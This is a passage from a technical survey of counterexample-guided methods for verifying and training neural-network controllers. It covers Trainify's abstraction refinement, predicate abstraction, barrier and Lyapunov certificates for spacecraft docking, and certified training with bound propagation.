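Simply counting successful runs gives a tighter bound for this one specification. If all 100,000 runs succeed, the failure probability is at most about 0.0138% at the same confidence, roughly a third of the published bound. The finite model gives a weaker bound, but it can answer other questions without new simulations. Coppola and colleagues use it to show that the cell reaches 50% charge within 33.75 minutes and 70% within 49.25 minutes, with the same probability and confidence.

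The guarantee holds for the distribution the samples came from. Coppola and colleagues drew starting voltages and temperatures uniformly, and suggest that a manufacturer could use its own data instead. The labels also describe the cell only at the moments when readings are taken, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a brief voltage peak within a 15-second step.

### What a spurious failure costs

Zhu's programs continue to imitate the network, and the battery controllers continue to maximise the same reward, so neither method trains a controller to avoid the reported failure. A spurious counterexample therefore can't cause a good action to be labelled as bad, but it can lead the designer to add controllers that the system doesn't need.

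For the one-variable system with u = −0.5x, the proof by interval arithmetic requires dividing the starting interval into five pieces for two steps, as before, but 145 for ten. The same controller is safe on all 145 pieces, so training a new one for each would add 144 unnecessary training runs.

The second round of the battery study took eight training runs of 16 million steps each, compared with one in the first round. Coppola and colleagues don't report how many counterexamples failed in their own simulated charges, so it's unclear whether the first controller's failures were real. They could check this from the stored runs with almost no extra work.

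There is some indirect evidence that the failures were real. *Aging-Aware Control and Verification of Li-Ion Battery Systems* (Touloujian, 2024), a thesis on an earlier version of the project with a different cell, reports voltage and temperature violations with a single controller. It attributes them partly to the controller's inability to distinguish the start of a charge from a later stage. The 2025 controller receives the elapsed time, so this explanation may not apply to it.

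If the failures are spurious, the designer can keep the controller and use longer label sequences, which remove false paths but can weaken the guarantee. For a standard charger, Touloujian needed sequences of 12 labels to remove the unwanted loops from the finite model. The model grew to 23,146 sequences, and with 21,705 sampled runs the guaranteed probability fell to about 84%. More runs would improve the bound but require more simulation.

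It would be sensible to rerun the counterexamples in simulation first, then retry the proof for the same controller on smaller regions or with a finer model. Training new controllers takes more work, and makes sense when a simulation confirms the failure or the new proof attempts don't succeed.

### When the division stops

Zhu and colleagues state that their loop may never end, because the boxes can become arbitrarily small. It does end if, for some size r, verification succeeds for every box that extends at most r from its centre. The loop then never shrinks a box below r/2, so each new counterexample is more than r/2 from all the earlier ones in at least one variable. At most (1 + 2W/r)ⁿ such points fit in a starting region of width W with n variables.

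If W is twice r, this limit is 25 for two variables and about 3.8 trillion for 18. In the experiments, the 18-variable system needed only one program, so the worst case is a poor guide to typical behaviour.

If the system can't be kept safe from some starting state, no such r exists and the loop halves the box around that state forever. The loop can also keep halving forever when the invariant's degree is too low. For the pendulum, the solver found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours, but it verified one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. A practical implementation would need a minimum box size. Below that size, the designer would simulate the remaining starting states and try a richer program or invariant.

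The battery loop stops when the finite model contains no failing path, which can happen even if some rare starting conditions still fail. Coppola and colleagues increase the number of regions in each round and set no upper limit, but one division was enough. The guarantee applies to the average failure probability over all the regions. If every remaining failure fell in one of the eight equal regions, that region's failure probability could be 0.36%, and with 100 equal regions it could be 4.4%. A guarantee for each region would need enough sampled runs in every one, so smaller regions would require more simulation.

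## Trainify: refining the state partition after each failure

After a failed proof, the loops in the previous section divide the starting states and synthesise more controllers. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) instead makes the verifier's model of the system more precise. In 2022, Jin, Tian and colleagues combined CEGAR with reinforcement learning in *Trainify*, which divides the whole state space into cells, splits cells after each failed check, and continues training the controller on the finer division.

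### CEGAR in its original form

A model checker explores every path through a finite system, which becomes impractical when the system has too many states. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) proposed checking a smaller model that merges groups of states. The merged model has a transition from one group to another whenever some state in the first group leads to some state in the second. The merged model is therefore an over-approximation, so a property that holds on all its paths also holds for the real system.

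The loop has four steps:

1. Model-check the merged model.
2. If the property holds, stop.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the real system. If a real run can follow it to the end, report it as a true counterexample.
4. If no real run can, find where the path breaks, split the merged state there, and return to step 1.

For example, suppose a vehicle has four states: parked, slow, fast and crashed. A parked vehicle can only become slow, a slow one can only return to parked, and a fast one crashes. A vehicle that starts parked never becomes fast, so it never crashes.

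Merging slow and fast into a single state, "moving", creates the path parked → moving → crashed. The first transition comes from parked → slow and the second from fast → crashed, so no real run follows both. The replay starts at parked and reaches slow, which leads only back to parked. Splitting "moving" into slow and fast removes the false path, and the next check succeeds.

For finite systems, Clarke and colleagues prove that the refinement loop ends with either a proof or a true counterexample, as long as the property's counterexamples are paths or loops. A merged state can usually be split in many ways, and finding the split that keeps the model smallest is NP-hard, so they use a faster method that finds a good split but not always the best. They applied the procedure to a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which two versions of an existing model checker had failed to verify.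 After three refinements, the procedure found a subtle error in the design.

Replay is harder when the state is continuous, because each merged state contains infinitely many real ones. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues later developed a refinement procedure for such systems in *Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*.

### Training on cells

Trainify starts by dividing the state space into a grid of boxes. Its neural network takes the lower and upper bounds of the box containing the state as input, rather than the exact state, so a system with n variables needs 2n inputs. The network therefore outputs the same action everywhere in a box. The simulator applies that action to the exact state, and training otherwise uses standard algorithms such as deep Q-networks.

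After training, Trainify builds a finite model of the closed loop. For each reachable cell, it evaluates the network once to get the action. It then calculates the smallest and largest value each variable can take at the next step. These values define a box, and every cell that overlaps the box becomes a possible successor.

A model checker tests the required properties on this model. If one fails, the counterexample consists of the cells where it fails. Trainify cuts each of these cells in half along every variable that appears in the property, then resumes training. Ignoring the other variables keeps the number of cells from growing as fast. For a system with 12 variables and a property that involves two of them, each split produces 4 cells instead of 4,096.

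### What the shared view removes

Verifiers for neural controllers usually have to bound the network's output over a whole region of states. Trainify avoids this approximation because its network has only one output per cell, so the network's size matters little to the check. In the mountain car task, where a weak car has to climb a hill, going from 16 to 200 neurons per layer raised Trainify's verification time from 27 to 29 seconds. When Jin and colleagues trained standard networks of the same sizes and checked them with the verifier Verisig 2.0, the time rose from 46 to 3,709 seconds.

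The approximation of the system's motion remains. It has two parts: the box around the next states, which can cause the wrapping effect described earlier, and the rounding from that box to whole cells. The paper's mountain-car example shows the size of each. The next position is p + v and the next velocity is v + a − 0.0025 cos(3p), where a is the action. Take the cell with p from 0 to 0.2 and v from 0 to 0.02, and let a be 0.001. The next position lies between 0 and 0.22, and the next velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165, which doesn't match its formula.)

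This box has about 13% more area than the true set of next states. But on a grid of equal cells, it overlaps four cells, with four times the area of the original cell. In this example, rounding to whole cells adds far more error than the box does.

One of the four is the original cell, so the model contains a run that stays there forever. That run violates the property that the car eventually reaches the hilltop, which Jin and colleagues use to illustrate refinement of this cell. The property involves only position, so Trainify splits only position. Each half can still lead to itself, because a car with zero velocity keeps its position for one step and the next velocities still overlap the cell's range, so splitting position further never removes the loop. Jin and colleagues report a proof of this property but not the sizes of their cells, so it's unclear how the tool avoided such loops.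 It may have started with a much finer division of velocity.

Trainify could miss a violation in two other ways. It finds the bounds of each box with a numerical optimiser, which can miss the true maximum of a nonlinear function and return a box that is too small. Its model also goes directly from one control step to the next, so Trainify can't detect violations between steps.

### Refinement without replay

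In Trainify, Jin and colleagues skip the replay step and refine "without checking whether the counterexamples are real or not". Replaying a path would require the exact starting state that produces it, and the model records only the cell. They accept that skipping this step leads to extra rounds of training and verification, but argue that the finer cells also improve performance.

The one-variable system from the first section shows why the same response can work for both kinds of failure. The next state is x + u, x starts between 0 and 1, and states below −0.2 are unsafe. Suppose the partition starts with two cells, one from −1 to 0 and one from 0 to 1, and training always produces an action of −0.5 times the cell's midpoint. A state on the boundary between two cells belongs to the upper one.

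| Round | Cells | Lowest state in any real run | Lowest cell in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 to 0 | Real failure |
| 2 | 4 | −0.125 | −0.5 to 0 | Spurious failure |
| 3 | 7 | −0.0625 | −0.25 to 0 | Spurious failure |
| 4 | 12 | −0.03125 | −0.125 to 0 | Proof |

The original controller, u = −0.5x, was safe. The first failure is real because the coarse controller applies −0.25 even at x = 0. Splitting the cells fixes this by letting the controller use a smaller action near zero. In the next two rounds the controller is already safe, and splitting only makes the model more precise. The final proof holds for unlimited time, whereas interval arithmetic with the original controller needed 145 pieces to cover ten steps.

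Like the methods in the previous section, Trainify does not turn counterexamples, spurious or true, into penalties or labels. The reward stays the same, so the trained policy may choose the same unsafe action in both halves of a split cell. For the mountain car, the reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the hilltop, and it does not account for the second property, a minimum speed at a certain position. Jin and colleagues do not prove that their loop ends.

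As with the battery controllers, it would make sense to simulate first and retrain only if a run fails. A falsifier could try many states in the starting cell. If it found no violation, the tool could split the cells but keep the old actions. In the one-variable example, this would have avoided the second and third rounds of retraining. If the falsifier found a violation, the designer could add a penalty for it to the reward.

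### Results on six tasks

Jin and colleagues ran 16 checks, covering nine properties on six systems, some with two network sizes. Trainify's controllers passed all 16, and no violations occurred in simulation. The table shows one property for each system, with the smaller network where there were two. Times are averages per round.

| System | Property | Training, Trainify / standard (seconds) | Trainify's check (seconds) | Reward, Trainify / standard |
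|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Reaches the hilltop | 306 / 297 | 26.8 | −112 / −116 |
| Pendulum | Angle stays within 90° | 771 / 501 | 1.2 | −131 / −133 |
| Cart with a pole | Cart and pole stay within limits | 135 / 101 | 3,266 | 500 / 500 |
| B1, a two-variable test system | Reaches the target | 52 / 31 | 89.0 | −120 / −120 |
| B2, a two-variable test system | Reaches the target | 17 / 9 | 1.2 | −29 / −26 |
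| Tora, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm | Two variables stay within limits | 402 / 217 | 1,132 | 50 / 50 |

The paper doesn't report the number of refinements or the final number of cells, so the total amount of work is unknown, as is the share that went into removing spurious failures.

Verisig proved 8 of the 16 properties for the standard controllers. It doesn't support six of the others, and it returned "unknown" when checking whether the two B2 controllers reach the target. Simulations of those two found 27 and 23 violations, so both controllers do fail. The comparison of proofs is also uneven because Trainify kept training its controllers until they passed, while the standard ones got no feedback from a verifier.

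Trainify's controllers earned more reward than the standard ones in four of the ten pairs, the same in four and less in two. Both losses were on B2, where the standard controllers sometimes missed the target. The coarse partition also made Trainify's controllers less sensitive to noise in the measured state, because a small error often leaves the state in the same cell.

### Paths the policy would not take

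A verifier that merges states in which the controller chooses different actions can produce another kind of spurious path. Every transition on the path is physically possible, but at some state the controller would not choose the action the path takes. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) describes such paths for neural networks that choose actions in planning problems such as stacking blocks.

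Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example would also crash if it accelerated while slow, but its controller brakes when slow and accelerates only when fast. The merged state "moving" then has a transition labelled "accelerate" that leads to a crash, because the controller accelerates in one of the two states merged into it. A replay that uses only the physics can follow a path in which the parked vehicle becomes slow, accelerates and crashes. Checking the controller's action in the slow state shows that this path is spurious, because the controller brakes there.

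Vinzent and colleagues test for this in two stages. A solver first ignores the network and looks for real states that follow the path's actions from a permitted start to an unsafe state. If there are none, the path is spurious in the usual sense. Otherwise, the second stage runs the network on each of those states in turn. If the network's choices all match the path's actions, the counterexample is true. If not, the algorithm refines the model at the first mismatch.

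The better of Trainify's two refinement methods looks for a "witness", another state in the same merged state for which the network chooses the required action. It then adds a condition that separates the witness from the failing state. If the slow vehicle has speed 1 and the fast one has speed 3, the condition is "speed below 3".

The test examines only one sequence of real states, so it can reject a path that the controller would follow from a different start. Checking every sequence at once would need a formula with a copy of the network for each step, which takes much more computation. Vinzent and colleagues prove that testing one sequence is enough in a finite system, because each refinement separates at least two states that the model had merged. The loop therefore ends with a proof or a true counterexample.

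With a limit of 12 hours per network, this method proved 14 of 27 networks safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. General-purpose model-checking algorithms found some of the unsafe networks faster but proved none safe. In the 20 completed runs, about a third of the rounds dealt with paths that the network would not take, so these paths are a substantial source of spurious failures.

The interval failure in the first section was of this kind too, since it paired x = 0 with an action that the controller takes only at x = 1. This mismatch can't happen within one of Trainify's cells, because every state in a cell gets the same action. But for larger systems, Trainify can simplify its model further by merging all cells that agree on the variables in the property. Those cells may have different actions, so the mismatch can occur again.

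### The cost of a finer partition

The number of cells can grow quickly with the number of variables. Ten intervals per variable give 100 cells for two variables, 10,000 for four and a trillion for twelve. Trainify's slowest checks were on Tora and the cart with a pole, which both have four variables. For the cart, each extra round takes about 57 minutes, almost all of it spent on the check.

Using too few cells can reduce performance because the controller has to apply one action to very different states. In the one-variable example, even the final controller keeps x moving slightly around zero, whereas the original one brings it steadily towards zero. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023), measured how many cells a controller needs to reach a given reward. They compared a constant action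 in each cell with a linear function of the exact state:

| System | Cells with constant actions | Cells with linear functions |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 4 | 1 |
| B2 | 100 | 4 |
| Cart with a pole | 254 | 16 |
| Quadrotor with 12 variables | 412 | 1 |

Linear functions are still simple enough that Flow*, the verifier VEL uses, can handle them without approximating the network. Flow* also encloses the motion within each control step, which Trainify ignores. For the quadrotor, it computed 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while two verifiers for ordinary neural controllers timed out after two steps. However, Tian and colleagues add cells until the reward is high enough and don't use counterexamples to decide where to split.

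Repeated training is another drawback. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, criticise methods that verify during training as inefficient and say they can fall short on both reward and the required properties. They propose a competing method, and Trainify's published results don't show it falling short on the properties. The efficiency criticism is harder to assess without the number of rounds. A later section describes a method that repairs single cells without retraining the network.

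A failed check also doesn't show whether any controller could succeed on the current cells. *Counterexample-guided Control* (2003) addresses this by treating control as a game between the controller and the system, so a counterexample is a strategy in that game instead of a single path. A designer could learn from such a strategy that more training on the same cells is pointless, whereas Trainify's counterexamples concern only the controller it has just trained.

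*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2026) extends the method of Vinzent and colleagues to systems with random outcomes. It checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen limit. A single path is generally not enough to show that the limit is exceeded, because the limit applies to the combined probability of all unsafe paths. The paper reports that this makes refinement much more complex, with several sources of spurious counterexamples. Like the 2023 method, it verifies a finished network and doesn't train a new one.

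## Spacecraft docking: counterexamples to a safety certificate

Trainify, like most of the verifiers described so far, follows sets of states through the closed loop one step at a time. A certificate, such as the polynomial E that Zhu and colleagues used for the Duffing oscillator, instead has conditions that a solver can check at each state separately. More recent methods train a neural network as the certificate, together with the controller. A counterexample is then a state where the certificate's conditions fail, though the controller may still be safe.

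### Checking one inequality instead of whole runs

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at an equilibrium. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every run. Abate compares it to stored energy, which the system keeps losing until it comes to rest. For the loop x⁺ = 0.5x, the function V(x) = |x| works because 0.5|x| is less than |x| for every nonzero x. This inequality covers runs of any length from any starting state.

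A barrier certificate proves safety. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use a function B with three conditions for a system x′ = f(x):

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0, so B is decreasing there.

Suppose a run went from a starting state to an unsafe one. B would change continuously from zero or below to a positive value, so there would be a last moment at which B was zero. B couldn't be decreasing at that moment, because it would be positive from then on. This contradicts the third condition, so no such run exists.

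The solver never has to compute a run, so no error builds up from step to step. The formula also needs fewer copies of a neural controller. Checking 50 steps directly requires 50 copies, whereas a certificate's condition for one step needs only one, plus two copies of the certificate.

The hard part is finding the function. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, because the theorem's converse doesn't hold in general. But Zhao, Zeng and colleagues point to results showing that, under moderate assumptions, many safe systems have a barrier certificate.

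### The docking task

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, apply this approach to a spacecraft that has to dock with another one in orbit. The state consists of the craft's position (x, y) relative to its target and its two velocities. Thrusters push the 12 kg craft with a force of up to 1 newton along each axis. The motion follows

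x″ = 2ny′ + 3n²x + F_x/m and y″ = −2nx′ + F_y/m,

where F_x and F_y are the thrusts, m is the mass, and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the target orbits.

The craft must slow down as it approaches the target. At a distance of r metres, its speed must not exceed 0.2 + 2nr metres per second, which is about 0.22 at 10 metres. The goal is a square with sides of 0.7 metres, centred on the target. The craft starts at rest with both coordinates between −a and a, and any position more than 1 metre outside that range is unsafe.

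Mandal and colleagues first trained controllers of seven sizes with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested each controller in 4,000 simulated runs. Six of the seven docked in at least 99% of their runs, but the share of safe runs among those six ranged from 5% to 100%, so learning to dock was much easier than learning to obey the speed limit.

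They also tried to prove that the craft would dock by dividing the state space into cells, as Trainify does. The resulting finite model contained cycles outside the docking region even when the craft did dock, and making the cells smaller didn't remove them. They attribute this to the craft's behaviour at velocities near zero. Trainify had a similar problem with the mountain car task.

### Training the certificate and controller together

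The docking certificate V proves both safety and arrival. It has to satisfy three conditions, with constants α > β and ε > 0:

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state;
- V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ε whenever V(x) ≤ β and x is outside the goal.

A run starts with V at or below β, and V falls at every step, so the run can't reach an unsafe state. V also has a lower bound, so it can't fall forever, and the run has to reach the goal eventually.

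Mandal and colleagues simplify training with a technique they call filtering. They set V to −10 throughout the goal and 1.2 throughout the unsafe region, and the network supplies V everywhere else. The second condition then holds automatically. They also relax the third condition so that any step into the goal satisfies it.

The controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate has two of 30. The loop has three steps:

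1. Train both networks on sampled states until the loss is zero.
2. Use Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, to look for a state that breaks the first or third condition.
3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, sample points near the state it returns, add them to the training data and go back to step 1.

The nearby points make the networks less likely to correct only that one state. For the same reason, the learning rate in retraining is 50 times lower than in the initial training.

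The loss is the sum of two averages. With [z]⁺ again meaning the larger of z and 0, they are

- the average of [V(x) − β + δ₁]⁺ over the sampled starting states;
- 10 times the average of [V(x⁺) − V(x) + ε + δ₂]⁺ over the other relevant samples with V(x) ≤ β.

The small margins δ₁ and δ₂ make training stricter than the final check. Marabou checks only that V falls by 10⁻⁷ per step, while the training target is 10⁻⁴. This makes the condition more likely to hold between the samples too.

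The third condition applies only where V ≤ β, so the learner can avoid this part of the loss at a difficult state by raising V above β there. This is fine for states the craft never needs to visit, but not for starting states. Mandal and colleagues therefore make sure that the training data contain enough starting states.

Because the required drop is so tiny, the proof also gives almost no information about how long docking takes. With β = 1, if V never falls below −10, the proof allows up to 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one step per second. In simulation, most of the initial controllers took 50 to 60 steps on average.

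### Encoding the motion

The docking problem suits Marabou, which works with piecewise-linear functions. The equations of motion are linear, so if the thrust is constant during a step of T seconds, the next state is an exact linear function of the current state and the thrust. The solution contains sines and cosines of nT, but these are constants once T is fixed. The two networks and the limits on thrust are piecewise linear too. The encoding therefore adds no approximation error to the craft's motion from one reading to the next.

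The speed limit needs an approximation because it depends on the lengths of two vectors. Mandal and colleagues replace the circles that describe these lengths with polygons, chosen so that the encoded unsafe region contains the whole real one. An eight-sided polygon, for example, can overstate a speed by up to 8%. A craft close to the target could then count as unsafe while moving along one axis at 0.19 metres per second, which is within the limit. A counterexample based on that state would be spurious. Polygons with more sides reduce the error but make the check slower.

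The proof covers the craft's state only at each reading. The published equations don't fix T, the time between readings, but *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) studies a docking system with the same mass and orbital rate and takes T = 1 second from a standard benchmark. With that T and the acceleration bound from the braking cart, the craft could drift about a centimetre past the outer position limit between two safe readings.

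The speed limit is even less of a concern. The thrusters can accelerate the craft over 150 times as strongly as the orbital terms do in this region, so its velocity changes almost linearly during a step. Apart from a tiny correction, its speed is therefore highest at one of the two readings. The limit itself also changes slightly during the step, and with both effects included, the craft could exceed it between readings by roughly 0.0003 metres per second. Small margins could cover both gaps, but the discrete-time proof doesn't include them.

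### Results

Mandal and colleagues ran five trials for each starting region, with a limit of 12 hours per trial. They compared filtered certificates with plain ones, which require the network to learn V everywhere.

| Starting region | Plain: trials verified | Filtered: trials verified | Filtered: rounds | Filtered: average hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 to 10 | 1.4 |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.9 |
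| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 to 3 | 1.8 |
| ±4 m and ±5 m | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

The rounds and hours cover only the successful trials. Both versions used the same training loop, so the comparison is good evidence that filtering helps on this task.

To cover larger regions, they trained several pairs of networks in sequence. The first controller docks from within ±3 metres. The second starts from within ±5 metres and only has to reach the region that the first certificate covers, where the first controller takes over. Five stages cover ±11 metres. The last stage succeeded in all five trials, taking one to five rounds.

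The fastest complete sequence took 5.7 hours, counting only the quickest trial at each stage. Three of the five first-stage trials failed, so matching that time would require running several trials in parallel. The original benchmark starts 150 metres from the target, so the proof covers only the final approach.

### What the counterexample refutes

Unless the polygon approximation introduces an error, a state that Marabou returns violates one of the conditions. But the conditions depend on both networks, so the counterexample shows only that this certificate doesn't work for this controller.

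For example, the loop x⁺ = 0.5x converges to 0 from x = 1. Suppose the candidate certificate V has V(1) = 1 and V(0.5) = 1.2. V rises on the first step, so x = 1 is a counterexample even though the controller works. Replacing V with |x| would prove convergence without changing the controller.

Joint training doesn't necessarily make that choice. It can remove the counterexample by lowering V(0.5), by raising V(1), or by changing the controller so that the next state has a lower V. Suppose V(0.7) is 0.9. A weaker controller that moves x from 1 to 0.7 would satisfy the condition at x = 1, but it would converge more slowly. If it scaled x by 0.7 again, it would reach 0.49, where V is probably still close to 1.2. The solver could then return x = 0.7 as a new counterexample, and the learner would have weakened a good controller without making the certificate valid.

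A counterexample can also be a state that the craft never reaches. The third condition covers every state outside the goal with V ≤ β, including positions and velocities that no run from rest produces. The controller might really fail from such a state, but that failure wouldn't affect the docking task. Raising V above β at that state would be enough to remove the counterexample.

Simulation can help tell these cases apart. If the run from the returned state docks safely, the certificate is at fault, and the designer could freeze the controller and retrain only V. If the run fails, the designer would still need to check whether the craft can reach that state from a permitted start. Mandal and colleagues retrain both networks in every case, and their results don't show how much of the improvement came from retraining each one.

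Unlike a spurious trajectory, a certificate counterexample gives the learner something to correct even when the controller is safe. In the example above, the inequality gives a loss of at least 0.2 at the single state x = 1, and the learner can reduce that loss by changing V.

### Solver tolerance near an equilibrium

The docking certificate doesn't need to decrease inside the goal, whereas a Lyapunov function has to decrease everywhere except at the equilibrium. The Lyapunov function's rate of decrease shrinks to zero as the state approaches the equilibrium, which causes problems for solvers with limited precision.

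One such solver is dReal, which researchers often use when the formulas contain functions such as sine or tanh. If dReal finds no counterexample, the condition holds. If it returns one, the state may still satisfy the condition, because dReal checks for violations only to within a tolerance δ. For the condition V′ < 0, a true counterexample has V′ ≥ 0, but dReal may return any state where V′ ≥ −δ.

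Suppose V changes at the rate V′ = −|x|², and δ is 10⁻⁴. The condition holds at every state except the equilibrium. But V′ is at least −10⁻⁴ wherever |x| is at most 0.01, so dReal may return any point within 0.01 of the equilibrium. Retraining doesn't help, because V′ is always zero at the equilibrium and close to zero around it, so dReal can return another such point in every round. Making V fall 100 times as fast, or making δ 100 times smaller, would only reduce the radius to 0.001.

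Researchers therefore exclude a small ball around the equilibrium and prove stability inside it by other means. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) give a recent example in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*. They fit a model to recorded data, then train a controller and a Lyapunov function for that model, each a network with one hidden layer of 80 neurons. Their first test is the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos.

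Training requires V to fall at a rate of at least 0.01|z|², where z is the rescaled state. This minimum rate equals the tolerance of 10⁻⁴ when |z| = 0.1, the radius of the excluded ball. If a certificate meets the training requirement, V therefore falls faster than the tolerance everywhere outside the ball.

In the second test, a magnetically levitated iron ball, the excluded region has a radius of only 0.04. The training requirement guarantees that V falls at a rate of only 0.000016 at the region's edge, well below the tolerance. The proof still succeeded, perhaps because V fell faster than required.

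Hu and colleagues first look for violations with search methods that need less computation than dReal, and call dReal only when these find nothing. They start 30% of the searches near the edge of the excluded ball, where verification is particularly likely to fail. When dReal returns a small box of states, they sample points around it and keep only those that violate the training conditions. This filter keeps tolerance artefacts out of the training data. But without the excluded ball, verification could keep failing without producing any new points to train on.

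Inside the ball, they treat the closed loop as a linear system plus a small remainder. For a quadratic function W(z) = zᵀPz, where P is a matrix they compute, they derive

W′ ≤ −(q − K|z|)|z|².

Here q measures how strongly the linear part pulls the state towards the equilibrium, and K depends on the size of the second derivatives. W decreases as long as |z| is less than q/K. Since the surfaces of constant W are ellipsoids, a run can enter the ball and briefly leave it again before settling. The ball's radius therefore has to stay below a somewhat smaller threshold:

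| System | Radius of excluded ball | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Magnetic levitation | 0.04 | 0.062 |

Hu and colleagues estimate the second derivatives by sampling many points and taking the largest value, which weakens this part of the proof because the true maximum may be higher. The threshold is inversely proportional to K, so the Lorenz result would hold even if K were eight times too low, but the levitation result would hold only if K were no more than about 1.5 times too low. They also sample only inside the ball, although a run can briefly leave it. A guaranteed bound over a slightly larger region would fix both problems.

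### Larger training margins

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues train a controller with 5 neurons and a barrier certificate with 10, then verify them with iSAT3, another interval-based solver. If verification fails, they make the training conditions stricter by increasing the margins in the loss, then train again without using the solver's counterexamples. The larger margins absorb the errors from interval arithmetic and from their approximation of the network.

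In their main example, a car has to stay within 5 units of a straight line. Verification failed when the three barrier conditions had no margin in training, but succeeded once the third had a margin of 0.01.

The verified controller was safe but ended up far from the line in simulation. Requiring B to be higher in the unsafe region reduced the error, and extra loss terms for stability brought the car close to the line. The barrier conditions don't require good performance, so a designer who wants it has to include it in the training.

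Larger margins don't always make verification easier. The third condition depends on the dot product of B's gradient and the system's velocity. If the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, the product can be large and negative just because the velocity is high, and a small error in the gradient's direction can still change its sign. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues add a loss term that increases the angle between the two vectors.

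They also verified a controller for the Duffing oscillator, with the same starting region and safety limits that Zhu and colleagues used. One small controller and one neural certificate covered the whole region, while the earlier method needed two programs. Training took 219 seconds on average and verification about 5. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues were imitating an existing network. The newer proof also assumes the controller reacts continuously, so it doesn't cover an action held for a whole control step.

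### Using a certificate that failed

A failed certificate can also guide reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, NBCRL, that starts with a neural-network controller trained for performance. The tool encloses the network's behaviour with a polynomial and searches for a barrier certificate. If the controller isn't good enough to yield a valid one, NBCRL adds the failed certificate to the reward as a penalty and continues training with the new reward. The paper reports results for nonlinear systems with up to 12 variables.

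This kind of penalty could help with the first section's example of a car going too fast to stop. A barrier function gives every state a value, so it can penalise the car's speed several steps before the crash. It may do this well even if its conditions fail elsewhere in the state space.

The penalty can also apply to the wrong states. With the faulty V from the earlier example, it would discourage a learner from making the correct move from 1 to 0.5. Such errors can waste training time or make the controller worse, but they can't produce a false proof, because each new controller still needs a valid certificate. A final proof shows that the penalty didn't prevent success. To test whether it helped, researchers would need to compare it with further training on the original reward, using the same amount of computation.

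In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) use an imperfect certificate more cautiously. They train barrier functions for driving controllers and accept that parts of the boundary remain uncertified. When a state violates the conditions, they relabel it as safe or unsafe and retrain the barrier function. In one example, violations initially affected more than half of the boundary, and retraining brought the function much closer to a valid barrier.

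They then use the barrier function to choose where some training runs begin. After 150 updates of a controller trained with PPO, they occasionally start a run from a state on the boundary, so the controller gets more practice in nearly unsafe situations. If the boundary is in the wrong place, some of this practice is less useful, but the choice of starting state doesn't penalize correct actions.

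## A planar quadrotor: training on verified bounds

The certificate loops in the previous section train on individual states and call the verifier only after training. The trained networks may satisfy the conditions at every sampled state and still be very slow to verify, because training does nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds. Certified training puts those bounds into the loss. At each update, the verifier bounds the required inequality over whole boxes of states, and the learner adjusts the networks to improve the bounds. Certified training calculates the gradient directly, whereas VEL, which also trains on a verifier's output, has to estimate it by running the verifier on many perturbed controllers.

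### The loss and its gradient

Suppose g(x) ≥ 0 is the inequality to prove for every state x in a region, such as a certificate's decrease condition. The learner divides the region into n boxes. For box i, the verifier computes a lower bound bᵢ(θ), a number that g never falls below anywhere in the box. The bound depends on the networks' parameters θ. Li and colleagues define the loss as the average shortfall:

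L(θ) = (1/n) Σ max(0, −bᵢ(θ)).

If L is zero, g is at least zero throughout the region, so the inequality holds. As with VEL's loss, a positive L doesn't show whether the violation is real.

Their verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, handles linear operations exactly and encloses each nonlinear one between two straight lines. For example, many networks use the function ReLU(z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, then

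αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for any α from 0 to 1. If z can't change sign within the box, ReLU is linear there and the verifier needs no approximation.

For x between −1 and 1, the smallest value of h(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x is 0, at x = 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with αx gives the lower bound (α − 0.5)x, which is −0.5 at its lowest if α = 0. The verifier can find the exact minimum without changing h, either by setting α = 0.5 or by splitting the interval at zero so that ReLU is linear on each half.

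Computing the bound takes only matrix multiplications and similar operations on the networks' weights, so software that differentiates an ordinary neural network can differentiate the bound too. Li and colleagues report that one pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient calculation.

### Splitting boxes during training

In branch and bound, the verifier splits any box whose bound is inconclusive. Certified training can also split such boxes while the networks are still changing.

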